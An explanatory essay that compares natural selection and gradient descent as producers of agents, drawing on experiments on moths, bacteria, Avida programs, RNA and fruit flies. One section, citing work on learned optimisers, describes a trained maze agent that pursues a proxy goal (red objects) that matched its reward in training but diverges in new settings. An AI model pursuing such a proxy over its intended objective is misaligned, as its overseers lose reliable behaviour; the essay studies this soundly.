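# Which kinds of agents evolution and gradient descent tend to produce

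## What does it mean to say that an optimisation process produces agents?

An optimisation process repeatedly changes something and keeps the changes that score better on some measure. Two examples are natural selection, which shaped every living organism, and gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks. Both have produced agents, which are systems whose actions depend on what they sense and reliably bring about certain outcomes. People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence often reason from one process to the other, especially from human beings to the AI systems that training might produce. How far this reasoning holds depends on which kinds of agents these processes tend to produce. Researchers in biology, learning theory and the study of trained networks have all worked on that question, but they use the words "agent" and "tends" in different ways,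 which causes much of the disagreement.

### The two processes at work

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable differences affect how many descendants its members leave. The peppered moth, the textbook example, has a pale form and a dark form, determined by variants of a single gene. Dark moths became common in Britain during the industrial revolution, when soot blackened the bark on which the moths rest by day, and became rare again as the air cleared. To find out whether birds were responsible, the biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths over six years in a garden near Cambridge and noted which had vanished by four hours after sunrise. Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) analysed his data after his death in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*. A dark moth's chance of surviving the day was about 91 per cent of a pale one's, with a margin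 of error from 84 to 97. This difference compounds because a moth lives for several days, and the dark share of the moths caught nearby fell from 12 per cent in 2001 to 1 per cent in 2007, without any moth changing colour or needing to prefer being pale.

Biologists define the fitness of a type of organism as its expected reproductive success in a given environment. Dark-winged peppered moths, for example, had high fitness where tree bark was sooty but low fitness where it was clean.

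Gradient descent works on numbers. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, and training requires a measure of how badly the calculation does on example data, the loss. The method finds, for every parameter at once, the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest, and shifts the parameters a little the opposite way. Konkuk University's *Lab2-1. Linear Regression via Gradient Descent* gives the rule in one line, which in plain notation reads:

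new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss at old w)

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single parameter, w, and is trained on two pieces of data. An input of 1 should give 2, and an input of 2 should give 4. The average squared error is 2.5(w − 2)², and its slope is 5(w − 2). Each step of gradient descent multiplies the slope by the learning rate η, a small positive number, and subtracts the result from w. If w starts at 0 and η is 0.1, the slope is −10, so w moves to 1. There the slope is −5, so w moves to 1.5, then to 1.75, halving its distance from 2 each time. Training therefore brings the model close to doubling its input, although nobody wrote that rule into the procedure.

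A training objective is the measure an optimisation process uses to score its products. Examples are a loss, which training lowers, and a reward, which it raises.

Grouping evolution and gradient descent together is a little contentious. A reader of Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation*, an essay on selection and prediction, objected that gradient descent has no pool of competing candidates and so hardly counts as selection. Another replied that it selects among all the possible small steps, and that both processes work locally with little or no foresight. For the definitions here, it is enough that both processes make changes and that a score determines which ones persist.

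### Agency by degrees

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives one sharp definition, under which a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

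Abram Demski, in his reply *Selection vs Control* (2019), thought this line leaves out too much. He went up a scale from a bottle cap through a thermostat, a plant and a guided missile to a chess program. Only the chess program clearly searches, but things seem to become agent-like before that point. This is a good reason to treat agency as a matter of degree, with four grades that differ in how a system gets from what it senses to what it does.

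The lowest level is the heuristic, a fixed rule that links a situation to a response without comparing possible outcomes. A plant that flowers once the days reach a certain length follows such a rule. So does an image classifier, which applies the same calculation to every picture and outputs a label.

A system with feedback control acts, senses how its situation has changed, and adjusts. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food this way, changing direction more often when nutrient concentration stops rising. A thermostat's control program regulates room temperature in a similar way.

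A learner changes its own rules in response to results. A pigeon that gets grain for pressing a bar starts pressing it more often. A program that chooses which of five headlines to show visitors, and shifts towards the ones they click, is also a learner. A trained network may not be. Gradient descent alters the network during training, but if engineers then freeze its parameters, it keeps learning only if its fixed calculation includes some way of adapting to recent inputs. Demski similarly notes that people often use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to produce an effective agent, but much less often use it as the agent itself.

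A planner predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses among them. For that it needs a world model, meaning internal information from which one can read off predictions about the effects of its actions. The essay *Control vs Selection* offers the example of a person who considers a few blueprints and then builds only one house. A chess program likewise examines a great many moves and plays one. When a system that searches in this way comes out of training, without a programmer having written the search, it is a learned optimiser, or in the vocabulary of Hubinger and colleagues a mesa-optimiser. (When training yields one is a matter for the evidence on trained networks.)

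The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a similar ladder in the 1990s, which Godfrey-Smith (2025) describes in *Towers and Trees*. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures test options internally and discard the bad ones before acting. Gregorian creatures use social tools, above all language. The learner and the planner match Dennett's middle rungs. Heuristics and feedback control both sit on his Darwinian rung, but they are worth separating because much competent behaviour in nature consists of correction without learning or planning.

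The grades fit pieces of behaviour better than whole organisms. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants only carry out heuristics, while Demski compares them to very complex thermostats. Both can be right, because the same plant can flower by a fixed rule and bend its shoots towards the light by continual correction. Guided missiles are also hard to place in a single grade. One might track its target in a simple world model but compute its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives, though Demski says he is not sure how real missiles work.

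### Selected behaviour and predictive behaviour

A system can be very good at reaching an outcome for two reasons. Selection may have kept its behaviour because it led to that outcome in the past, or something may have predicted the outcome and acted on the prediction.

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, filmed selection acting on bacteria in a dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide. They divided the dish into bands with increasing doses of the antibiotic trimethoprim, starting with none at the outside and rising to 3, 30, 300 and then 3,000 times the dose that stops ordinary *E. coli*. They placed bacteria in the drug-free bands. The bacteria spread until they met a dose in which they could not grow, and stalled until a mutant arose that could live in the next band. Its descendants spread through that band and stalled at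 the following one. After about ten days the bacteria had spread across the strongest band, and samples from it showed a 10,000-fold rise in resistance.

No bacterium worked out how to defeat the drug, as a variant of the experiment illustrates. When a drug-free zone was placed directly beside the highest dose, the bacteria never got across. Partly resistant mutants appeared in the blurred border where the drug had diffused, but their lineages advanced no further. Barring luck, a mutation spreads only if it helps the bacteria where it occurs, even if it could be the first half of a future solution.

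Douglas contrasts drug-resistant bacteria with a hacker looking for a way into a secure system. The hacker can drop a dozen approaches because she foresees that they would fail, and she can take a first step that gains her nothing because the third step depends on it. If she understands computers well, she can also get past a defence that nobody has met before. Douglas expects behaviour produced by selection to carry over to new circumstances much less well, and he warns against reading intention into it.

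Selection and prediction can overlap. A program that searches ahead in Connect Four also tries many options and keeps the best, and some of Douglas's readers suggested that prediction is often just selection carried out internally. That seems right, but the two still differ in where failures happen. A bacterium that cannot tolerate the dose stops growing, whereas the program's bad moves occur only in its model of the game and use only computing time. However, as Demski notes, the search can do no better than the model.

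Many processes mix selection and prediction. Douglas's examples are humans evolving to be good at lying, people breeding dogs, and the game-playing program AlphaZero, which trains on games it generates itself. He adds that every predictive system emerged from a selective process at some point and often keeps traces of it. A person's plan for the weekend is predictive, for example, but natural selection produced her capacity to plan and, at least in part, the wants that the plan serves.

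### The score and the goal

We therefore need to distinguish the training objective, which belongs to the process, from whatever the product pursues. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, once training ends, what the network does depends only on its internal workings, and the objective matters only through how it shaped them.

Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In training, all the doors happen to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things then get the same reward, so further training on those mazes will not favour either one. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent still goes to the door, while the second goes just as competently to the red objects. Redness is a proxy goal here, meaning something an agent pursues that went along with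 a high score in the environment that shaped the agent, but is not the score itself.

A product of optimisation may also pursue nothing at all. Hubinger and colleagues observe that any object can be described as maximising something, even a bottle cap, which maximises behaving like a bottle cap. Such a description fits whatever the object does, so it doesn't help predict its behaviour. Describing an agent higher up the scale as having goals is useful because it helps predict what the agent would do in a maze it has not yet seen.

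### Three meanings of "tends to produce"

The claim that natural selection tends to produce simple organisms, or that gradient descent tends to produce planners, could be about the most common product. Which product is most common depends on the weighting, or what one chooses to count. The pseudonymous writer tailcalled, in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024), points out that a minute ocean bacterium comes first by number of individuals, plants by mass, and algae and grasses by energy flow.

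The claim could instead be about the most likely result of a fresh run. In the doubling model above, every run ends at w = 2. A run that starts at w = 10, for example, moves to 6, then 4, then 3, and ends at 2. Google's *An iterative approach*, part of a course on machine learning, says that starting values do not matter for problems of this type. Google's *Linear regression* explains that the loss of a linear model forms a single bowl, so a run that settles has found the lowest point. Larger networks have no such guarantee. Nobody can rerun the history of life, but small parts of it do repeat. On the antibiotic plates, a defect that raises the mutation rate arose independently at least six times. Other parts depend on accidents. *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution* reports that in one of Darwin's finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, past beak measurements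 account for only about 14 per cent of the variation in later ones, largely because unpredictable droughts change which seeds are available. A second run with different weather could well have produced different beaks.

The claim could instead be about the most likely result given that the product is highly capable. This is the meaning that matters when engineers will discard everything that fails a demanding test. Even among bacteria, the most capable are not always the most common. In runs with a second drug, ciprofloxacin, Baym and colleagues found mutants behind the advancing front that were more resistant than the bacteria at the front. Their relatives had blocked their spread, so they stayed in small spots. When the researchers moved some of these mutants ahead of the front, they grew where the bacteria at the front could not.

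The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a thousand training runs produce 980 heuristics and 20 planners, and 5 of the heuristics and 15 of the planners pass a hard test. A new run then has a 98% chance of producing a heuristic, but a system that passes the test has a 75% chance of being a planner. If a company then makes a million copies of one successful planner, planners will far outnumber heuristics, but the next run will still have a 98% chance of producing a heuristic.

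The argument from human evolution is that evolution selected our ancestors for fitness but produced planners who do not pursue fitness as such, some of whom choose not to have children, so a capable AI need not pursue its training objective either. But most of what natural selection has produced, whether measured by number, mass or energy flow, is bacteria, plants and other organisms that do not plan and have no goals of the kind the argument is about. Anyone who treats humans as the guide to trained AI therefore has to explain in what sense evolution "tends" to produce planners like us, and why that sense applies to training.

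## Which organisms has evolution produced most of, and why are most of them simple?

Bacteria are by far the most numerous organisms, and plants have by far the most total mass. By some other measures, however, humans rank near the top.

### The census

Most of the figures come from three recent studies. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the mass of each major group of organisms from hundreds of earlier studies. It counts only carbon, because water content varies, and reaches a total of about 550 gigatonnes (Gt, billions of tonnes). *The sizes of life* (Tekwa, Catalano and colleagues, 2023) combines updated versions of these estimates with the range of body sizes in each group. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the mass of each kind of animal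 by the distance it travels in a year. For people, it includes journeys by car, train and plane, but not the weight of the vehicles.

| What one counts | What comes first | Figures | Where humans stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Bacteria | About 10³⁰ cells | 8 × 10⁹ people |
| Species | Insects | About 1 million described species | 1 species |
| Biomass | Plants | Plants 450 Gt, bacteria 70, fungi 12, archaea 7, protists 4, animals 2, viruses 0.2 | 0.06 Gt |
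| Biomass by body size | Microbes of about 10⁻¹⁵ g and plants of about 10⁷ g | 15 Gt and 65 Gt per tenfold range of size, against about 1 Gt at sizes in between | About 8,000 g per person |
| Energy captured | Plants, algae and photosynthetic bacteria | Land and sea produce roughly equal amounts | None, since people live on what other organisms capture |
| Mass moved | Sea animals | Sea animals 30,000 Gt km a year, wild land animals 100 | 4,000 Gt km a year |

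Masses count only carbon, except in the last row, which gives live weight. Archaea are single-celled organisms that look much like bacteria, and protists are amoebas and other mostly single-celled organisms with a nucleus.

By a rough estimate, there are more than 10²⁰ bacteria for every person. This comes from taking Tekwa and colleagues' figures for the mass of bacteria underground, in soil and in the sea, and dividing each by the mass of a typical cell there. A little under a tenth of these bacteria live in the sea, including *Pelagibacter*, the tiny bacterium that tailcalled's essay puts first.

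Counted by individuals, most organisms are small. The smallest *Pelagibacter* cells contain 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ grams of carbon, so the carbon in one person would make about 15 billion billion of them. Across life as a whole, the number of individuals falls roughly eightfold with each tenfold increase in body size. Among animals, too, nematode worms are the most numerous group but make up only about 1 per cent of animal mass.

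Ranking organisms by biomass favours those with long-lasting tissue. About 70 per cent of plant mass is stems and tree trunks, which are mostly wood and do very little. About 90 per cent of bacterial mass lies deep underground, where cells take from several months to thousands of years to replace themselves. Excluding both, Bar-On and colleagues still put plants first, with about 150 Gt of roots and leaves against 12 Gt of fungi and 9 Gt of bacteria. Their total for all bacteria, including those deep underground, could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the updated figures in *The sizes of life* add up to only about 28 Gt. Bar-On and colleagues give plants a 90 per cent chance of being the heaviest kingdom.

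The same biomass has two peaks when sorted by body size, one of microbes and one of large plants. These peaks are also uncertain, because the estimate at any size could be off by a factor of 10 to 100.

Fast-growing organisms make up a larger share of life when measured by the energy they capture than by their mass. Photosynthetic organisms in the sea contain only about 1 Gt of carbon, yet they produce about as much new living matter as all the plants on land. This is because they grow and get eaten within days, whereas a tree trunk may stand for centuries.

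Measuring movement as mass times distance favours large bodies that travel far, and engines most of all. Vehicles account for about four-fifths of human movement. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that human walking alone amounts to 600 Gt km a year, probably more than the movement of all wild land animals combined, although their upper bound for those animals is 700. In the sea, plankton and small fish migrate about a kilometre up and down the water column each day, which adds up to more than 1,000 Gt km a year, and other fish move far more than that.

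The best support for the claim that evolution mostly produces planners is probably this last row, or a comparison by mass of single species instead of whole kingdoms. Humans weigh 0.06 Gt in total, about as much as all Antarctic krill and roughly ten times as much as all wild mammals. But these successes are recent. Human movement has grown about 40-fold since 1850, which implies that people then moved only about as much mass as wild land animals do today. Natural selection cannot have done much in so few generations. The growth came from farming, medicine and engines, so the figure measures what people built with their brains more than the effects of selection.

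All these rankings sort organisms by their bodies, but what kind of agent an organism is depends on how it gets from what it senses to what it does. A giant sequoia has an elaborate body with a vast number of cells, but it regulates its growth without planning. Only animals have nervous systems, and in the census they make up about 0.4 per cent of living mass, with an upper estimate of 2 per cent. If planning needs a nervous system, as seems likely, then at least 98 per cent of life by weight does not plan.

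### Passive and driven trends

Life almost certainly began with small, simple organisms, and the largest and most complex species known appeared late. This pattern can arise without evolution pushing organisms towards complexity, as Gregory (2008) explains in *Evolutionary Trends*, using a distinction that the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea drew in 1994. In a driven trend, most lineages tend to change in the same direction. In a passive trend, lineages change in different directions, and the average rises only because a limit blocks change in one direction. For example, a living thing cannot have fewer than one cell, so a group that starts out single-celled can only spread towards more cells.

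A small calculation shows how this works. It starts with 256 lineages at level 1, the lowest possible level of complexity. In every round, a quarter of the lineages at each level rise one level, a quarter fall one level, and half stay where they are. Lineages at level 1 cannot fall, so three quarters of them stay.

| Round | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
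| 0 | 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 192 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 160 | 80 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 140 | 84 | 28 | 4 | 0 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 126 | 84 | 36 | 9 | 1 | 1.73 |

Level 1 remains the most common level however long the process runs, even though the highest level and the average rise every round. After 100 rounds, the average is about 6 and the most complex lineage will typically have passed level 20, but level 1 still holds the most lineages, at 11 per cent, slightly more than level 2. Somebody who looked only at the most complex lineage in each round would see steady progress.

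If half the lineages rise each round, a quarter fall and a quarter stay, then after 100 rounds the average level is about 27 and hardly any lineages remain at level 1. We would expect a strongly driven trend to move nearly all lineages upward in this way. But there are still on the order of 10³⁰ bacteria, so life as a whole looks much more like the table.

A passive trend can occur even when selection is acting. Each rise or fall in the table could be an adaptation to local circumstances, as long as those circumstances do not all favour the same direction. Selection can also create the lower limit, by eliminating organisms too simple to survive. Conversely, a trend can be driven without selection. Gregory gives the example of an arthropod with a row of identical limbs. The limbs can differ in many more ways than they can be the same, so almost any change to them will make the animal more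 complex. The even odds in the table are also an assumption, since mutation may supply simpler variants more often than more complex ones, or the reverse.

McShea proposed three ways to tell passive trends from driven ones. One is to check whether the minimum complexity has risen along with the maximum and the average, as it would if simple lineages were all becoming more complex. Another is to look at a group of related species well above the lower limit of complexity. If the overall trend is passive, the group should spread out about equally toward simpler and more complex forms, but if the trend is driven, the group should have a long tail on the complex side, as the whole distribution does.

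The strongest test counts how often descendants are more complex than their ancestors and how often they are less complex. It works only with ancestors some way above the limit. In the table, lineages that leave level 1 can only rise, whereas those that leave level 3 rise and fall equally often.

None of the tests is conclusive. The minimum complexity can rise by chance if the simpler groups go extinct. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011) point out in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* that the minimum can also stay the same in a driven trend, if the complex newcomers live differently from the simple organisms and do not displace them. Fossils rarely show which organisms descended from which, so researchers usually have to compare earlier and later members of the same group.

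Horses show why the details of a trend in body size can matter. From 55 to 20 million years ago, they stayed between about 10 and 50 kilograms. They then diversified, and some lineages grew while others stayed the same size or shrank. Museums and textbooks long presented this history as a steady increase in size, which they would not have done if the only surviving horses had been dwarfs.

McShea applied the same reasoning to intelligence in primates. If most primate lineages have been under pressure to become more intelligent, we might expect our own to continue in that direction. But if the trend is passive, an intelligent lineage such as ours is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it. We can't tell which is right from the existence of one very intelligent species.

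### Gould's wall and two replies

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case for a passive trend in *Full House* (1996). He compared the history of life to a drunkard staggering at random beside a wall, which represents the least complexity a living thing can have. Life started next to the wall, so random changes make some lineages more complex even if nothing pushes them in that direction. On this view, bacteria have always been the typical form of life. Gould also suggested that most lineages may have a slight tendency to become simpler.

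Peter Corning, who writes on complex systems, argues in *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity* that organisms cannot become complex by chance alone. Larger and more complex bodies need more energy and materials, so natural selection will remove them unless they bring in at least as much as they use. He also thinks Gould's suggestion about a tendency towards simplicity is absurd, because life had to become complex before it could become simpler.

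Corning is right that complexity has drawbacks, and this is a serious problem for anyone who thinks complexity literally changes at random. But it does not show that the trend is driven by selection favoring complexity in general. Selection could favor complexity in some places and simplicity in others, and lineages would still spread away from the minimum level of complexity.

Corning is correct that no lineage that started at the bottom can end up below its starting point. But the charge of absurdity fails, because complex lineages can exist even when every lineage above the bottom is more likely to fall than to rise. Suppose the earlier calculation is changed so that in each round a lineage has a 20 per cent chance of rising and a 30 per cent chance of falling. Over time, each level comes to have two-thirds as many lineages as the level below it. A third of all lineages are then at level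 1, and about one in forty is at level 10 or higher.

Turney gives a different reply in *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend*, using a computer model built to show that selection can produce a lasting trend. Gould's side of the debate often assumes it cannot, because selection only adapts organisms to their local surroundings, and these keep changing. Each organism in the model is a string of ones and zeros, and its fitness is the number of positions at which it matches a target string. After every 100 births, each digit of the target has a 20 per cent chance of flipping. Mutations lengthen and shorten the strings equally often, and the mutation rate is heritable.

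In ten runs of 10 million births, the strings kept getting longer. When Turney held the target constant, the mutation rate fell to zero in all ten runs, after about 165,000 births on average, and growth stopped. Mutations had become more harmful than useful, so strings that didn't mutate outcompeted those that did. In this model, growth continues only if the target keeps changing, with roughly a tenth of it changing every 100 births.

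Turney claims only that a driven trend of this kind is possible. That seems about right, because the model gives longer strings a large built-in advantage. An extra digit might match the target and can never reduce the number of matches, and copying a long string carries no penalty. The model leaves out exactly the drawbacks that Corning insists on, and these can be decisive in real organisms.

### Complexity with and without selection

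A simulation can show what would have happened without natural selection, which fossils cannot. Yaeger and colleagues used Polyworld, a simulated world in which simple agents move, eat, mate, and attack each other. A small neural network controls each agent, and the agent's genes determine the network's structure. The researchers scored the complexity of each network's activity, with high scores when the network's parts both specialise and work together.

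They ran ten simulations with natural selection, each for about 400 generations, and recorded the time of every birth and death. They then reran each one from the same start with selection switched off. Whenever an agent was born in the original run, the program picked two parents at random, and whenever one died, it killed an agent at random. Each population therefore stayed the same size as the original and mutated in much the same way, but how well an agent behaved no longer affected its chances of surviving or reproducing.

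For roughly the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without it, but then it levelled off in the selected populations. The random runs overtook them by about step 7,000 and stayed ahead, with an average score of about 0.33 against 0.275. Seven of the ten selected populations remained near the modest level they had reached early on. Complexity in the other three rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a new and better behaviour had spread.

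The early rise is less informative than the levelling-off, because the founding agents could not keep up their numbers and had to improve or die out. Once the agents were good enough at surviving in their world, most changes to their networks made them worse, and selection removed these changes whether they made the networks simpler or more complex. The random populations drifted past them in complexity because no selection removed useless complexity. When the researchers instead rewarded complexity directly, the score rose to around 0.9, but the agents mostly spun in circles.

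Yaeger and colleagues conclude that selection acts on complexity within a species, but can favour more, less or the same amount depending on the circumstances. A mixture of such pressures across many species could look passive overall, so Gould could be right about the whole tree of life even if selection drives nearly every change in it.

Harder environments can raise the complexity an organism needs to do well enough. Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, evolved virtual bodies to move around and found that they became more complex than chance would predict. When complexity was penalized, more of it evolved in complex environments than in a simple one. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, evolved small brains to run through a maze. The minimum complexity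 of these brains rose with their fitness, which suggests that performing well required a certain amount of complexity. A population can therefore consist mainly of simple agents while its best performers are all fairly complex.

Even where complexity would be an advantage, a lineage still has to evolve it. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* using Avida, a system of small computer programs that copy themselves, make copying errors, and compete for processing time. Their ancestor program was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself. Programs that evolved the ability to carry out any of nine logical operations ran faster and so reproduced faster.

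The most difficult operation, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks every position where they match. The only logical operation in the programs' instruction set is NAND, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 everywhere else. A program needs at least five NANDs to perform EQU. Performing one of the easiest operations multiplied a program's speed by 2, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

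The operation EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations of programs where simpler operations were also rewarded. It never evolved in another 50 populations where only EQU was rewarded, although these populations produced more distinct programs. When the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. So the programs needed rewards for some intermediate steps, but no particular step was essential.

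Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage in full, counting a step each time an offspring differed from its parent. The logic operation EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of the 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The 110th step destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND as a rewarded operation and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this damaged form. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers repaired the earlier damage, the program could no longer perform EQU. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for the task. It also used 22 of those 35 for simpler operations.

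Other lineages took between 51 and 721 steps, and the parents of the first organisms to perform EQU could already perform between four and eight of the simpler operations. EQU could evidently evolve by many routes, yet more than half of the populations had not evolved it when the experiment ended. Simple organisms are also common, then, because a complex ability may be valuable and still be out of reach if the intermediate stages bring no benefit. The same obstacle stopped the bacteria that faced the strongest antibiotic dose with no weaker doses in between.

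Avida also gave each program energy in proportion to its length, so the extra copying did not put longer programs at a disadvantage. In most of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU was longer than the ancestor, and the longest had 356 instructions.

### How selection removes complexity

Natural selection can simplify an organism very quickly when copying takes time and nothing makes up for that time. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues demonstrated this in the 1960s with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are stored in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. They put the viral RNA in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the building blocks for new RNA. At intervals, they moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube.

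In a bacterium, the virus has to supply genes for infecting its host and for making part of the copying enzyme. In the test tube it needed neither, because the researchers provided the enzyme. A shorter chain takes less time to copy, so any RNA that lost some unnecessary genes left more copies. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) report that the RNA multiplied faster and became smaller as the experiment went on, losing 83 per cent of its original length by the 74th transfer. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, a review of such experiments, all three original genes were gone. The remaining RNA included the stretch that the copying enzyme recognises.

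Published accounts disagree about the lengths. *Viruses and Evolution* reports that the RNA shrank from 4,217 units to 218 over 74 generations, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* reports a drop from 3,300 to 470. The famous figure of 218 does not fit the original paper, which reported a loss of 83 per cent. That would leave about 700 of 4,217 units. The 218 figure may come from later work on a different molecule. The original percentage is safer to use, and most of the genome disappeared in all of these accounts.

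The RNA lost only abilities it did not need in the tube. It could no longer infect bacteria, but the tube contained none. It could still adapt when conditions changed. When the researchers added a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that interferes with copying, the RNA gained three mutations over 25 transfers and became more resistant.

A later experiment made genes useful again. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (2022), the RNA had to carry the gene for its own copying enzyme, while the mixture supplied the machinery for reading it. Shortened RNAs that had lost the gene soon appeared. They kept the ends that the enzyme recognises, so enzyme made from other RNAs could copy them. These simpler RNAs were parasites and could not take over completely, because both they and the full-length RNAs needed the enzyme, and only the full-length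 RNAs carried its gene. The researchers kept the RNAs in tiny droplets, which allowed the full-length RNAs to go on reproducing alongside the parasites, and the single original RNA eventually gave rise to a network of several kinds.

Many biologists explain the small genome of *Pelagibacter* by a similar process called genome streamlining. Much of the open ocean is poor in nutrients, and DNA contains nitrogen and phosphorus, so a cell with less DNA needs less of both. In a population this large, selection can act on even very small reductions in what a cell needs. However, a cell with fewer genes has fewer ways to respond if its surroundings change.

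Animals too lose complex organs when the organs are no longer useful enough to justify the energy they take. Some that live in dark caves have lost their eyes. Gould argued that most parasites live in conditions that favour simplification, and some have lost much more than eyes. Myxozoans, for example, are microscopic fish parasites descended from relatives of jellyfish. Jellyfish use nerves and muscles to swim and catch food, but myxozoans have no nervous system. A myxozoan inside a fish is surrounded by food that the fish has found, so nerves for finding food would use energy and bring it very little benefit.

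## When does natural selection favour learning and planning over fixed behaviour?

Natural selection favours learning when the best behaviour changes too often for genes to keep up, yet stays the same long enough within one lifetime for experience to be a useful guide. Planning seems to also require that an animal can see or remember enough to make predictions, and that its surroundings offer several options with different outcomes. Many animals have evolved brains that use a great deal of energy, but a parasite surrounded by food gains little from a nervous system.

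### When learning pays

The biologist David Stephens worked out the main condition for learning in 1991. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises his finding that learning is useful when events change between generations but are regular within a generation. If the same food is safe in every generation, an inborn preference for it works from birth. If the safe food changes at random from one meal to the next, experience doesn't help.

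An invented example shows where the threshold lies. Suppose an insect can eat one of two plants, A or B, and only one of them is nutritious in each generation. Insects that eat the nutritious plant leave 2 surviving offspring on average, and those that eat the other leave 0.5. Some insects have an inborn preference and always eat A, while learners try both plants when young and then choose the nutritious one 90 per cent of the time. Trying both takes time, so learners leave a tenth fewer offspring than they otherwise would. A learner therefore leaves 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 1.665 offspring per generation, and has about 164 descendants (1.665¹⁰) after ten generations.

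| Generations out of ten in which A is nutritious | Descendants of an insect that always eats A | Descendants of a learner that is right 90% of the time | Descendants of a learner that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 164 | 10 |
| 7 | 16 | 164 | 10 |
| 8 | 64 | 164 | 10 |
| 9 | 256 | 164 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 164 | 10 |

Reliable learners leave more descendants than insects with a fixed preference for A if A is nutritious in eight generations out of ten, but fewer if it is nutritious in nine. When experience is a poor guide, as in the last column, the fixed preference already does better at seven generations out of ten. If learning reduced an insect's number of offspring by a fifth instead of a tenth, even reliable learners would have only about 50 descendants, and the fixed preference would do better at eight generations out of ten.

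In the eight-generation row, insects that always eat A end up with far fewer descendants than learners, even though they leave slightly more offspring in an average generation (1.7 compared with 1.665). Numbers multiply from one generation to the next, so the two bad generations cut the whole line to a sixteenth of what it would otherwise have been. Learners avoid such large losses because, although they make mistakes in every generation, they don't all make the same mistake at once.

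Environmental change can select for or against learning, as Dunlap and Stephens (2016) point out in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*. Change between generations favours learning by making inborn preferences worse, but change within a lifetime works against it by making experience less reliable.

An organism must also live long enough to benefit from learning. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* simulates foraging organisms that can learn efficiently in about 20 time steps, which is 4 per cent of a 500-step life but 40 per cent of a 50-step life. Learning evolved less often in the short-lived organisms, especially where the environment changed slowly or only a little, because genetic change could then keep up reasonably well. Short-lived organisms that did evolve learning learned for fewer steps than long-lived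 ones, but for a larger share of their lives. The same reasoning may help explain why bacteria mostly rely on fixed responses and feedback control. They can divide within hours, and their populations are so large that useful mutations arise often.

### Evolving better and worse learners

Fruit flies breed quickly enough for researchers to test Stephens's condition directly. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, kept populations of flies for 30 generations and varied how fixed the best action was from generation to generation and how reliably a fly's experience indicated it. These variables correspond to the rows and the last two columns of the table. Whether learning or non-learning evolved depended on the combination of the two, as the model predicts.

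Selection can also determine what an animal learns about. *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014) describes a second experiment, in which populations of flies lived with every combination of reliable and unreliable smells and colours. After 40 generations, flies from places with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from places with reliable colours did the opposite. Something similar seems to have happened in rats. In the wild, food often makes rats ill but hardly ever hurts their feet. A 1966 experiment found that rats learn to avoid a sweet drink if it makes them ill, but not if they get an electric shock to the feet when they drink it.

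The disadvantage of learning in the invented example was an assumption, but learning also has real disadvantages. Mery (2003), in *Experimental evolutionary biology of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, distinguishes several. A beginner makes mistakes and wastes time. For example, a young bird can starve because it cannot yet find food. Collecting and storing information also uses energy. An animal with a good learning system may be at a disadvantage even if it never learns anything, because it must grow and maintain the tissue.

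Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected flies for changing where they laid their eggs in response to experience. They used eight selected populations and eight control populations, with 150 adults from each in every generation. The selected flies evolved to learn faster and remember better, though they were no better at telling the options apart. Their improved learning ability also reduced their fitness, both when they used it and when they did not. Selection for other traits gives further evidence of a trade-off. According to *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, a review of the fly experiments, flies became worse at learning when researchers selected them for coping with poor food as larvae or for ageing more slowly.

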